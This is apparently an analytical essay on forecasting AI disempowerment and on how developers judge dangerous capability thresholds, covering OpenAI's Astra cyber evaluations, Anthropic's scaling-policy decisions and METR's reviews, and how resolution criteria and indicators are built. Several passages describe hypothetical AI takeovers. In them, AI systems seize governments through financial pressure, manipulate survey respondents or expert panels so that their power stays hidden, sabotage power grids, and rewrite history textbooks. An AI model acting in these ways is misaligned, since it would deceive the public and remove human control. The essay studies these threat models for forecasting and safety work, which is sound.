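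The two views give different results for a forecaster who is evenly split between a safe world and one with a 5% chance of extinction each year. The chance of surviving twenty years in the dangerous world is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Her probability for the dangerous world falls from 50% to 26% if she counts survival as evidence, but stays at 50% if she takes it for granted.

John Leslie's firing squad story supports counting survival as evidence. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. He could not have observed anything else, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. A defender of the anthropic shadow can answer that the prisoner existed before the shots, whereas humans might never have evolved if an asteroid had hit at the wrong time. That answer is not much use for AI, because people making forecasts in 2026 already exist and can decide now what they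 would conclude if they were still alive in 2046. It would be odd for their children to read the same records and reach a different estimate.

So the anthropic shadow seems a weak reason to dismiss quiet years. A more ordinary reason to be careful with them is that a catastrophe requires an attempt as well as an ability. Suppose AI systems would certainly succeed if they tried, but the chance of their trying is only 1% a year. The chance of twenty quiet years would then be about 82%, and seeing them would lower the forecaster's 50% only to 45%. Quiet years are therefore poor evidence against the ability, though they are decent evidence against frequent successful attempts. Failed attempts would be more informative, since people would survive to study them.

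### OpenAI's decision about Astra

AI developers can't wait for all these problems to go away, because they have promised to apply stronger safeguards when models reach certain capability thresholds. OpenAI's rules are in its Preparedness Framework. They put a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

- Find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems, without human help.
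- Invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI had reached this view the night before, after a few days of evaluations and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring for risky actions when the model was used as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company believed Astra did meet it. No earlier OpenAI model had been designated Critical,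 and GPT-5.6 Sol had stayed at High, the level below.

The extra testing took 25 days from the first announcement. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had already seen the answers in training, so its staff assembled 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws that were not in the test. In separate work with experts, Astra escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

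These examples demonstrate the dangerous ability itself, and most danger-defined milestones will never have evidence this good. OpenAI still had to use judgement, because the threshold refers to many critical systems and every level of severity, while the published examples concern a browser, one of its components and an operating system. A literal check would need a list of systems and a record of attempts against each. OpenAI's conclusion that the examples were enough seems reasonable. A company has some reason to avoid a label that delays its own product, so OpenAI's finding that the threshold was met is more believable than the opposite finding would have been.

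The date Astra gained these skills is less certain than the conclusion that it has them. OpenAI stopped being able to rule them out on 7 August and was satisfied on 1 September that Astra had them, but Astra presumably gained them earlier, at some point in training before the August tests.

### Anthropic's decisions about weapons and research speed

Anthropic's thresholds are harder to test. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to OpenAI's framework, has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

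Anthropic based its CB-2 decision mostly on comparisons between Opus 5.5 and an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. So the decision is only as sound as the earlier one about Mythos 5.1. Comparing each model with the one before can also hide a gradual rise in capability. If every model were 10% more capable than its predecessor, each step would look modest, but seven steps would nearly double the capability. Anthropic's list of specific weaknesses gives some protection against this, as long as its staff keep checking whether new models still have them.

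The threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to be about helping moderately resourced teams that had expert support. Under version 3.3 of the policy, a model meets the threshold only if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may be one, but a forecaster who made a prediction about CB-2 under the old wording would want to know who decides whether the threshold still means the same thing.

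The September system card gives two reasons for concluding that Opus 5.5 had not crossed the research threshold. The model was far from able to replace Anthropic's scientists and engineers, and internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July. The September card adds that external testing was consistent with its conclusion. METR, one of the external testers, had said that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

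About six weeks later, METR published the results of its longer investigation. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on a combined index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that most of the acceleration was due to AI. According to thezvi, Cotra wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

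An estimate of 1.9 cannot settle whether the true figure is above 2. If the confidence interval is treated as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that it is. The answer also depends on how much of the extra speed is due to AI. If AI caused 60% of it, a total of 1.9 would mean that AI alone raised the rate to $1 + 0.6 \times 0.9$, or about 1.5. With the same share, the total would have to be about 2.7 for AI alone to double the rate, and that is still inside METR's interval, so these numbers don't show whether the threshold has been crossed.

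Surveys of staff don't help much. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This could be consistent with research moving at only 1.9 times its old pace, which is roughly what would happen if AI made about half the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged. People are also bad at estimating such things. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

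Anthropic's private view in the summer was less definite than its public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months later. McCandlish said the same day that Anthropic would publish its own analysis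 in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

When Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 in February 2026, one reason it gave was that its preset capability levels had turned out much more ambiguous than it expected. It gave the example of biology, where models had become good enough to pass the quick tests. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a trial finishes, there are newer models.

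Anthropic also changed its policy because governments had been slow to act on AI safety and because some of the requirements at the higher levels were hard for any company to meet alone. Under the new policy, Anthropic puts less weight on declaring that a model is definitely above or below a threshold, and more on describing the overall risk in regular reports.

The complaint about ambiguity is believable, given how METR's measurements have gone since. It is also convenient for a company that would rather not stop, because an unclear threshold puts less pressure on it than a crossed one. Reports on overall risk still require judgement. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low in July and "low" by September, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also introduced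 updated thresholds for automated research and for new weapons. Anyone who compares the company's reports over time has to separate changes in the models from changes in the evidence and the rules.

### "Reached" and "not excluded"

A developer that waits for proof will usually act too late. OpenAI avoided some of that delay by tightening its controls when it could no longer rule out the Critical level. This works quite well as a way of deciding when to add safeguards, because missing a real danger could be far worse than losing some time and money to a false alarm.

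This precautionary approach works less well for dating a milestone. The date when a company can no longer rule out an ability depends on its tests as well as its models. A company with poor tests may lose confidence early, while one with better tests could keep ruling the ability out for months. A company that does not test for the ability may never announce anything. If a precaution was unnecessary, it is quite possible that nobody will find out.

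The standard of proof can change a milestone's date by months. Suppose evaluators start out doubtful that a model has some ability, and the odds they give it double every month. The probability takes about four months to rise from 5%, when they can no longer exclude the ability, to 50%, and another four to reach 95%, which most people would call established. With Astra, the gap between the announcements was only 25 days because OpenAI could test the ability directly. Where nobody can run such a test, the probability might stop rising at 30%.

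Developers also put the burden of proof in different places, so two companies with equally strong evidence can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI acted on Astra because it could not exclude the danger. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 was below its research threshold because its measures did not show a sustained doubling. Under the standard OpenAI used on 7 August, Anthropic's private view that a doubling was plausible would have been enough for a declaration in the summer. OpenAI would have declared nothing before September if it had waited for a positive finding.

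Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. They warn that disagreement about this can block coordinated action, as it has in climate negotiations. They propose that governments work out what they would need to be able to do across many possible crises, such as finding and shutting down a model that has copied itself to rented computers, and prepare for that without first agreeing on dates or likelihoods. This would reduce the harm from late evidence but would not make the evidence come sooner.

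For disempowerment, a precautionary declaration might never be replaced by a firmer one. Some evaluators could say today that they cannot exclude the ability, and others could say the same in ten years about equivalent AI systems. Forecasting when AI will reach "not excluded" therefore mostly means forecasting when a particular group of people will lose confidence in their tests.

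## Writing criteria that could settle the question

Nobody can resolve a question about disempowerment until its writer specifies what to check. Question writers have tried counting things such as living people, asking a named judge, and waiting for historians to agree. These methods fail in different futures, so the same belief about AI can lead to very different forecasts depending on which method the writer picks.

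### Counting survivors

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to get useful forecasts on hard questions, has tried to define the worst outcomes with numbers. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defines human extinction caused by AI as fewer than 5,000 people being alive at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause.

That is about one person for every 1.6 million alive today. With this cutoff, there might be survivors who knew the answer, but they would have no census to confirm it.

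The rule can give the wrong answer near the cutoff. It would produce a false yes if 4,000 people survived and their descendants repopulated the Earth, and a false no if 6,000 people held out in shelters until 2103 and then died. These cases matter little, because a disaster on that scale would be unlikely to stop so close to the cutoff. The term "proximate cause" could be a bigger problem. If a cult used an AI model to design a virus that killed almost everyone, somebody would have to decide whether the AI was a proximate cause or only a tool. Applying the rule can therefore require judgment as well as a count of survivors.

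In 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, used a broader definition for a study that brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical. Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which meant either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse was unrecoverable if it began before 2100 and either of these conditions then held continuously for at least a million years:

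- World GDP stayed below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, which is about 1% of its level in 2022.
- The human population stayed below 1 million.

The million-year threshold makes the word "unrecoverable" precise, but nobody could confirm such a collapse before roughly the year 1,002,000. The threshold is reasonable for researchers who want to compare two groups' beliefs, since they mainly need everyone to imagine the same event, but it doesn't help anyone who has to resolve the question.

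### Takeovers that leave people alive

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in an online exchange, estimating that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. By default, he expects the economy to expand massively after a takeover and whoever holds power to keep some humans alive.

In one of his examples, AI systems kill billions of people while seizing power, then leave the survivors a billionth of all resources, which could still support an enormous population. In another, they take over an AI company, form a partnership with a powerful country and gradually come to control it, without mass killing ever benefiting them. They might also win legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning nearly everything. In his strangest example, they kill all but a few people, preserve some frozen bodies in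 case they want humans again, and later bring humanity back. None of these futures would meet the definition, because the economy thrives or the population recovers.

Greenblatt acknowledged that people might disagree about how bad some of the peaceful versions are, but he counted them all as existential catastrophes because humanity loses control of its long-run future in each.

The researchers said they had wanted a definition closer to Toby Ord's, which includes the loss of humanity's long-term potential. After interviewing experts and revising the definition several times, they had no satisfying criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia", and they found the loss of potential even harder to define. Their advisers who were worried about AI risk thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of what mattered. The forecasts partly support this view, since the worried participants'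 median was 20% even for the narrow definition limited to those two outcomes.

Participants also estimated the chance of an outcome that people could check much sooner, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median worried participant gave this a 32% chance, and the median sceptic 1%. About 3 billion people would be left, so someone could probably still count the survivors. But that question also misses any takeover that kills few people.

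Greenblatt suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. He would also require that people either had not intended these systems to be their successors, or had intended this and would regret the result. He thought it unfortunate that the definition had to be so complicated. The authors called his suggestion helpful.

A criterion based on AI control of resources and power seems closer to what people fear than a death count. A death count is easier to check, but it measures what AI systems did to people, not what people can still decide. However, a control criterion brings back the problem of abilities that AI systems have but haven't used, which numerical thresholds such as death counts were meant to avoid. The paper concluded that control was the important thing to define and left the wording to a later project.

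### Asking Joe Carlsmith

A judge can consider evidence that can't be expressed as a number. One question from McCaslin and colleagues is whether anyone will have developed an APS system by 2030. It resolves yes if Carlsmith, who invented the term, says by then that he is at least 90% confident that such a system exists. If he is unavailable, FRI will ask a panel of experts nominated by people who were researchers in 2022 at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work.

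This avoids pages of definitions, and Carlsmith is unlikely to misunderstand his own concept. He could still get the facts wrong, especially if the best evidence concerns unreleased models that he cannot examine.

The 90% requirement makes a yes much more informative than a no. If Carlsmith is well calibrated, a yes will be wrong at most about one time in ten. A no could mean that he thinks APS systems are decades away, or that he is 85% sure one already exists.

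A forecaster has to allow for this. Let $m$ be her probability that the milestone has happened, $s$ the chance that the judge says yes if it has, and $f$ the chance that the judge says yes if it hasn't. She should then forecast

$$\Pr(\text{resolves yes}) = m\,s + (1-m)\,f.$$

Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that an APS system will exist by 2030. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Carlsmith would reach 90% confidence if one existed, and a 5% chance if none did. Her forecast that he will reach 90% confidence should be $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.05$, or 41%. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that she thought APS systems probably would not arrive by 2030.

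Metaculus distinguishes questions that track what a particular person or organisation says from those that use a source only as an approximation to the truth. This matters if the source disappears, because Metaculus will try to replace it with an equivalent unless the question says otherwise. Another expert can stand in for Carlsmith if the question is about APS systems, but not if it is about his opinion. FRI's fallback panel suggests that FRI cared about the systems rather than his opinion.

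### Who will still be there to ask

Named judges are more practical for 2030 than for later dates. Another of McCaslin and colleagues' questions relies on a panel nominated by Open Philanthropy's 2022 leaders, and the panel might have to vote as late as 2070. Someone who was 40 in 2022 would then be 88. Organisations can close even sooner. One question about the progress of alignment research by 2030 lists six organisations whose work counts. One of them, the Future of Humanity Institute, closed in April 2024, four months before FRI published the list.

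Question writers can specify how judges will be chosen instead of naming them. For example, Metaculus may pick a suitable replacement if a member of one of its Resolution Councils is unavailable. This allows the question to be resolved for as long as Metaculus exists, but it also gives whoever appoints the judges some control over the answer.

In one question, Rosenberg and colleagues made each participant the judge, so nobody had to be appointed. They asked in what year, if ever, participants expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future, and had at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the worried participants and 2450 among the sceptics. Nobody now alive is likely to live until 2450, and two people living through the same events could give different dates because they set different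 standards for "main force". Rosenberg and colleagues accept that the question is highly imperfect. A world in which people happily chose to follow the advice of AI systems might count as displacement, and it is unclear how to answer if humans and AI merge.

### What a panel knows

Having a panel judge whether a milestone has been reached reduces the dependence on one person's judgement. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts of whether most of its expert panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, under a definition that requires it to beat at least 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and expected it in 2050 if it happens. Using a panel is a sensible way to handle a term with so many meanings. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool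 for making sense of AI* (2023) mentions that the forecaster Misha Yagudin knew of at least five ways to define "human-level AGI" for a forecasting question.

According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a critique of the FRI survey, the survey's scenarios count a capability as achieved if some AI system can do the task cheaply and reliably, even if regulation or habit keeps people from using it. "Cheaply" means the computing costs no more than a suitable human professional would have earned in the same time in 2025, and "reliably" usually means at least as reliably as such professionals. Experts could apply these rules to accountancy by giving a system some accounting work, but they have no similar way to test for disempowerment.

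A majority vote is more reliable than a single judge only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each of nine judges has a 70% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If all nine rely on the same company report, the majority will be right only about 70% of the time, no more often than a single judge. The second case may be more realistic, because in 2026 much of the evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from a few companies and the evaluators they give access to.

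*AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2023, relies heavily on a proposed "resolution council" that would use its own judgement when a question had no other source. This is clearly useful for many entries. For example, nobody publishes a reliable figure for what the Chinese government spends on training AI models, but a diligent council could make a decent estimate. A council can also judge what would have happened in an experiment nobody ran. If nobody had built a superhuman Othello program that learned only from playing itself, AI researchers could probably still say whether 2020 technology would have allowed it.

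The list also includes a question about how much risk of extinction or permanent AI takeover comes from the first training run 10 times the size of GPT-4's, with versions of the question for runs up to 100,000 times the size. According to a note beside it, having the council resolve this question would somewhat defeat the purpose, since the council might know no more than the forecasters do. Forecasters would then earn points for predicting the council's opinion, whether or not it was well founded.

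A council is worth having if it will know something that forecasters currently don't. It might have several years of hindsight, or legal access to the companies' records and enough staff to read them. Question writers usually specify who will judge and how many must agree, but they should also specify what evidence the judges will see.

### When the judge has a stake

A judge is captured if someone with an interest in the answer controls or influences the verdict. This can happen without AI doing anything unusual. One question that McCaslin and colleagues took from an existing forecasting platform resolves yes if OpenAI declares by 30 June 2027 that it has solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI would have obvious reasons to want people to believe it had solved them. Expert panelists may also work for AI companies, which would give them a reason to understate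 the danger, or depend on funding from people who think the danger is great, which would give them a reason to overstate it.

For disempowerment, capture could also be part of the event itself. McCaslin and colleagues have a question that can resolve yes if, in a 2050 survey, more than 60% of the public in the three largest economies agree that an AI system chosen by an expert panel has more control over the world than the government of the richest country. A system with that much control might well influence the news that respondents read, possibly to make them believe their governments were in charge. The survey would work better for a system whose power was widely known and that did not try to hide it. It would also give a false no if thousands of separate AI systems held that power collectively.

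AI judges would be cheaper than people, and Bosse and colleagues have already built a system that resolves questions automatically. Automatic resolution seems fine for questions about court cases and hurricanes, but a question about whether AI systems have escaped human control should not depend on the judgment of one of those systems.

Some precautions are fairly easy. Judges can vote secretly, disclose who pays them and publish their reasons. The question writer can choose judges with opposing views and require a large majority. These measures would give some protection against ordinary pressure from employers and funders, but little against AI systems that already controlled what the judges could find out.

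### Waiting for the historians

McCaslin and colleagues also wrote a question about whether a government-led AI race would happen by 2040. It resolves yes only if two conditions are met. First, a single US programme or agency focused on AI research must receive at least 0.5% of federal spending over some four-year period before 2040. Second, by 2060, textbooks or surveys of experts must show a historical consensus that an AI race between the United States and another country had happened or was under way by 2040.

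The spending condition is easy to check but could produce a false yes, because a government can spend a lot without racing anyone. The historians would catch that error. They would also have twenty years for archives to open, officials to publish memoirs and people to calm down. Differences like the one between the private and public versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report often become public eventually.

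Historians may not agree, though. They have argued for over a century about who was responsible for the First World War, with far better records than anyone has of what an AI system could have done. If the question resolves to "no" when there is no consensus, a dispute among historians will produce the same answer as firm evidence that nothing happened. Textbooks and surveys might also disagree, so a careful question writer would choose one and state what percentage must agree.

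An unused ability is especially hard for historians to assess because they would have to judge an event that never took place. If the world came through the 2030s safely, many would probably conclude that it was never in much danger, because people tend to see what happened as more inevitable than it was.

The method also assumes that historians will still exist in 2060 and be able to write freely. After a successful takeover, AI systems might write the textbooks. They might write them honestly if they had nothing left to fear from humans, but a forecaster can't assume they would.

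### One question in three drafts

Suppose someone wants to ask whether AI systems will be able to disempower humanity by 2035. She decides that "able" means that at some moment before the end of 2035, an attempt would have at least a 50% chance of lasting success against the defences people had at that moment. She writes three versions:

- Population version. Yes if more than 60% of humanity dies within some five-year period ending by 31 December 2035, with AI as a proximate cause. Otherwise no.
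- Panel version. Yes if at least six of nine named experts say in January 2036 that they are at least 90% confident that AI systems had the ability. Otherwise no.
- Historians' version. Yes if at least two thirds of the historians of technology who answer a survey in 2060 agree that AI systems had the ability by the end of 2035. Otherwise no.

She then tries them on four imagined futures:

- Unused ability. From 2033 to 2035, AI systems run so many factories, networks and weapons that an attempt would have a 70% chance of success. They never make one. Better defences remove the danger in 2037.
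- Quiet takeover. In 2034, AI systems gain lasting control of the most powerful governments through bargains and financial pressure. Nobody dies, incomes rise, and most people believe that elected officials are still in charge.
- Engineered virus. In 2032, a cult uses an AI model to design a virus that kills 65% of humanity. No AI system could have taken power, even in the chaos that followed.
- Failed revolt. In December 2035, AI agents cut off electricity and communications in several countries for two weeks before engineers stop them. Company records that become public in the 2050s show that the agents never had more than a 2% chance of taking over.

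| Future | True answer | Population version | Panel version | Historians' version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused ability | Yes | No (wrong) | Probably no (wrong) | Uncertain |
| Quiet takeover | Yes | No (wrong) | Probably no (wrong) | Probably no (wrong) |
| Engineered virus | No | Yes (wrong) | No | No |
| Failed revolt | No | No | Quite possibly yes (wrong) | No |

Of these scenarios, the population version gives the right answer only for the failed revolt, and only because few people died. It would also be right if AI systems took over by killing most of humanity, but the answer would be of little use by then. The criteria could instead measure something closer to power, such as the share of the world's electricity that AI systems control and humans can't take back. That might detect the quiet takeover, but measuring it might require someone to try to take the electricity back.

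If she uses the panel, she has to choose which errors to risk. She could lower the required confidence from 90% to 50% to catch the unused ability, since experts who knew how much AI systems controlled might well think success was more likely than not. But this would also make a false yes more likely after the failed revolt, when the experts would vote within weeks of a frightening blackout. Postponing the vote until 2038 would give investigators more time, but after a quiet takeover it would also give the AI systems two more years to influence the panel.

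The historians do best here, partly because the example assumes they have records of the failed revolt. They may have no such records of the ability that was never used. Their version also takes 25 years longer than the others, so a government deciding in 2036 whether to shut anything down could not use it.

The three versions would also attract very different forecasts from the same person. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI systems will have the ability by the end of 2035. With some invented error rates, the earlier formula gives these results:

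| Version | Chance of yes if AI has the ability ($s$) | Chance of yes if it doesn't ($f$) | Her forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Panel | 40% | 5% | 19% |
| Historians | 50% | 2% | 21% |

The population version is mostly about whether AI will help to kill billions of people by 2035. She thinks that is unlikely, for reasons that have little to do with whether AI systems could take power. A newspaper that reported the first forecast as "experts see almost no danger" would therefore be badly misreading it.

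She might improve the panel version by letting the experts answer "we can't tell", which would resolve the question as ambiguous and leave it unscored. This is more honest than counting their doubts as a no. But Metaculus warns against questions with no clear way to resolve as no, and the experts may find it almost impossible to establish that AI systems lacked the ability. If "yes" and "can't tell" were the only realistic outcomes, forecasters would be scored only when the answer was yes, so their best strategy would be to say 99% whatever they believed. The panel therefore also needs a standard for a confident no, such as six experts each putting the chance that AI systems had the ability below 10%.

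Question writers could also ask all three versions and combine the forecasts. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* recommends groups of overlapping questions for vague concepts, because a summary of several can capture more than any one of them. It also warns that this takes more work, can be dull for forecasters, and still leaves "disempowering humanity" very ambiguous. Combining the versions would help with the engineered virus, where the panel and historian versions would agree and outweigh the death-count version, but not with the quiet takeover, where all three would probably resolve no.

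## Choosing observable proxies and measuring how much they tell

When no wording will settle a question well, its writer can leave it open and ask about something that people can check sooner. McCaslin and colleagues introduce this method with the question of whether climate change will kill or displace more than 2 billion people by 2100. The average global temperature in 2040 would not answer that question, but it would improve a forecast. They call the question that matters the "ultimate question" and look for indicators, which are earlier events or measurements that can serve as proxies for it.

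Thinking of indicators for an AI catastrophe is easier than knowing which ones are worth following. Forecasting platforms carry hundreds of questions about AI, and someone could follow them all without getting a much better idea of how dangerous AI will be. McCaslin and colleagues therefore collected indicators from experts and measured how much each one would change a forecaster's mind. They arranged the indicators in conditional trees, diagrams in which each event makes later events more or less likely and every branch ends at the ultimate question.

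### From an interview to a forecasting question

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters, who are generalist forecasters with a record of high accuracy on short-run questions. Each interview took about an hour and went roughly as follows:

1. The interviewee gave her probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.
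2. She listed events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. Each had to be at least 10% likely.
3. She picked the best one, added detail, and gave a new probability of extinction on the assumption that the event had happened.
4. She then did the same for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, to build a path of increasingly strong warning signs.

Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of their ideas led to one of the most valuable questions. FRI's staff wrote the resolution criteria afterwards, a task that takes practice few experts have.

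One expert described a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of an important part of life, for instance by blacklisting them, and the response is inadequate. The finished question resolves yes if any of several events happens in some country by 2030, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for a year or more, or stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

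People could check these numbers, but the question is no longer quite the one the expert had in mind. It doesn't require the response to be inadequate, and an ordinary fraud-detection system might satisfy the rule about frozen assets. McCaslin and colleagues mention that UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/20 over possible financial crime. That is more than one account for every 100 residents, although many of the freezes presumably lasted less than a year.

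The interviews produced 75 questions, too many to forecast carefully. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, while some of FRI's colleagues and collaborators guessed the views of worried experts. The questions that passed this first round got about 20 minutes each. For each one, the raters gave the probability that the indicator would happen and their probability of extinction if it did.

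The quick filter doesn't seem to have worked very well. It eliminated a question that the researchers brought back for a later survey and that the superforecasters eventually rated the most informative. As a check, the researchers had also kept one randomly chosen question from the bottom half of the rankings, and experts rated it the second most informative of the questions due by 2030.

### Measuring an indicator

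An indicator is informative if learning the answer would move a forecast a long way. To measure a move from probability $p$ to probability $q$, McCaslin and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

$D$ is zero if the forecast does not move, and it grows as $q$ gets further from $p$. If a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, then $D$ is the number of points she should expect to gain by switching from $p$ to $q$, assuming $q$ is right.

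She doesn't yet know which answer she will get, so the value of information (VOI) weights the two possible moves by their probabilities. If $U$ is the ultimate event and $c$ is the indicator, then

$$\text{VOI} = \Pr(c)\,D\big(\Pr(U\mid c)\,\|\,\Pr(U)\big) + \Pr(\text{not } c)\,D\big(\Pr(U\mid \text{not } c)\,\|\,\Pr(U)\big).$$

Someone who is almost certain about $U$ cannot expect to learn much from anything, so her figures will all be tiny. To compare people fairly, the researchers divide by the most that each of them could learn, which is what she would get from an oracle that told her whether $U$ will happen. This maximum is the entropy of her original forecast:

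$$H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The result is the percentage of her uncertainty that she can expect the indicator to remove.

Take a forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. She thinks an indicator is 20% likely and would raise her forecast to 25%. Her forecast if it does not happen has to be 6.25%, because her two possible forecasts must average out to the one she holds now: $0.2 \times 25\% + 0.8 \times 6.25\% = 10\%$. The two moves have sizes

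$$D(0.25\,\|\,0.10) \approx 0.0923, \qquad D(0.0625\,\|\,0.10) \approx 0.0089.$$

The value of information is then $0.2 \times 0.0923 + 0.8 \times 0.0089$, or about 0.0256. The entropy of a 10% forecast is about 0.325, so the indicator removes about 7.9% of her uncertainty.

The table compares this indicator with two others that the same forecaster might consider.

| Invented indicator | Chance that it happens | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
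|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate warning | 20% | 25% | 6.25% | 7.9% |
| Mild sign | 50% | 12% | 8% | 0.7% |
| Near-proof of catastrophe | 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 5.5% |

The near-proof is eight times as informative as the mild sign, although it is only one-fiftieth as likely. For small changes in a forecast, the information grows with roughly the square of the change, so an indicator that shifts the forecast twice as far is about four times as informative. Doubling an indicator's probability only about doubles the information. This favours dramatic events, unless they are very unlikely. If the near-proof had a one in 10,000 chance of happening, it would remove only about 0.05% of her uncertainty.

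Calculating this doesn't require knowing whether $U$ happens, so the measure works even for questions that nobody can resolve. But it describes what forecasters believe. If a forecaster is wrong about how an indicator relates to catastrophe, the indicator can score high and still be worthless. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the same people again once the 2030 questions have resolved, which would at least show whether they change their minds in the way they predicted.

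### What the raters found informative

The researchers compared 13 questions from the interviews with 10 popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold, where people trade on the answers. Seven or eight superforecasters rated each question. On average, they put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.25%.

Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in forty). Among later questions, those from the interviews were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question.

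It is unsurprising that the platform questions did worse, because users choose questions they find interesting or important in themselves, and nobody had selected these as indicators of extinction. Popular questions about AI-made films and about language models playing chess scored 0.00%. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the same superforecasters had helped filter most of the interview questions, while the researchers chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. The result is decent evidence that people can find better indicators if they look for them, but weaker evidence that they need hour-long interviews to do so.

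Eleven experts who were worried about AI also rated some of the questions. On average, they put the probability of extinction at about 17%. Each expert saw only a few questions, so each question got four to six ratings. The table gives the average percentage of uncertainty that each group expected a question to remove.

| Question | Due by | Sceptical superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|
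| AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the response does not noticeably reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI locks many people out of their assets, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think that a pathogen able to threaten extinction is possible and will be fairly cheap to make | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
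| Spending on AI is high, experts think alignment is very hard, and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system both passes tests of general ability and shows signs of being aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes a Turing test under the terms of a well-known bet (platform question) | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI systems buy over $1 million of goods or services a year by themselves | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

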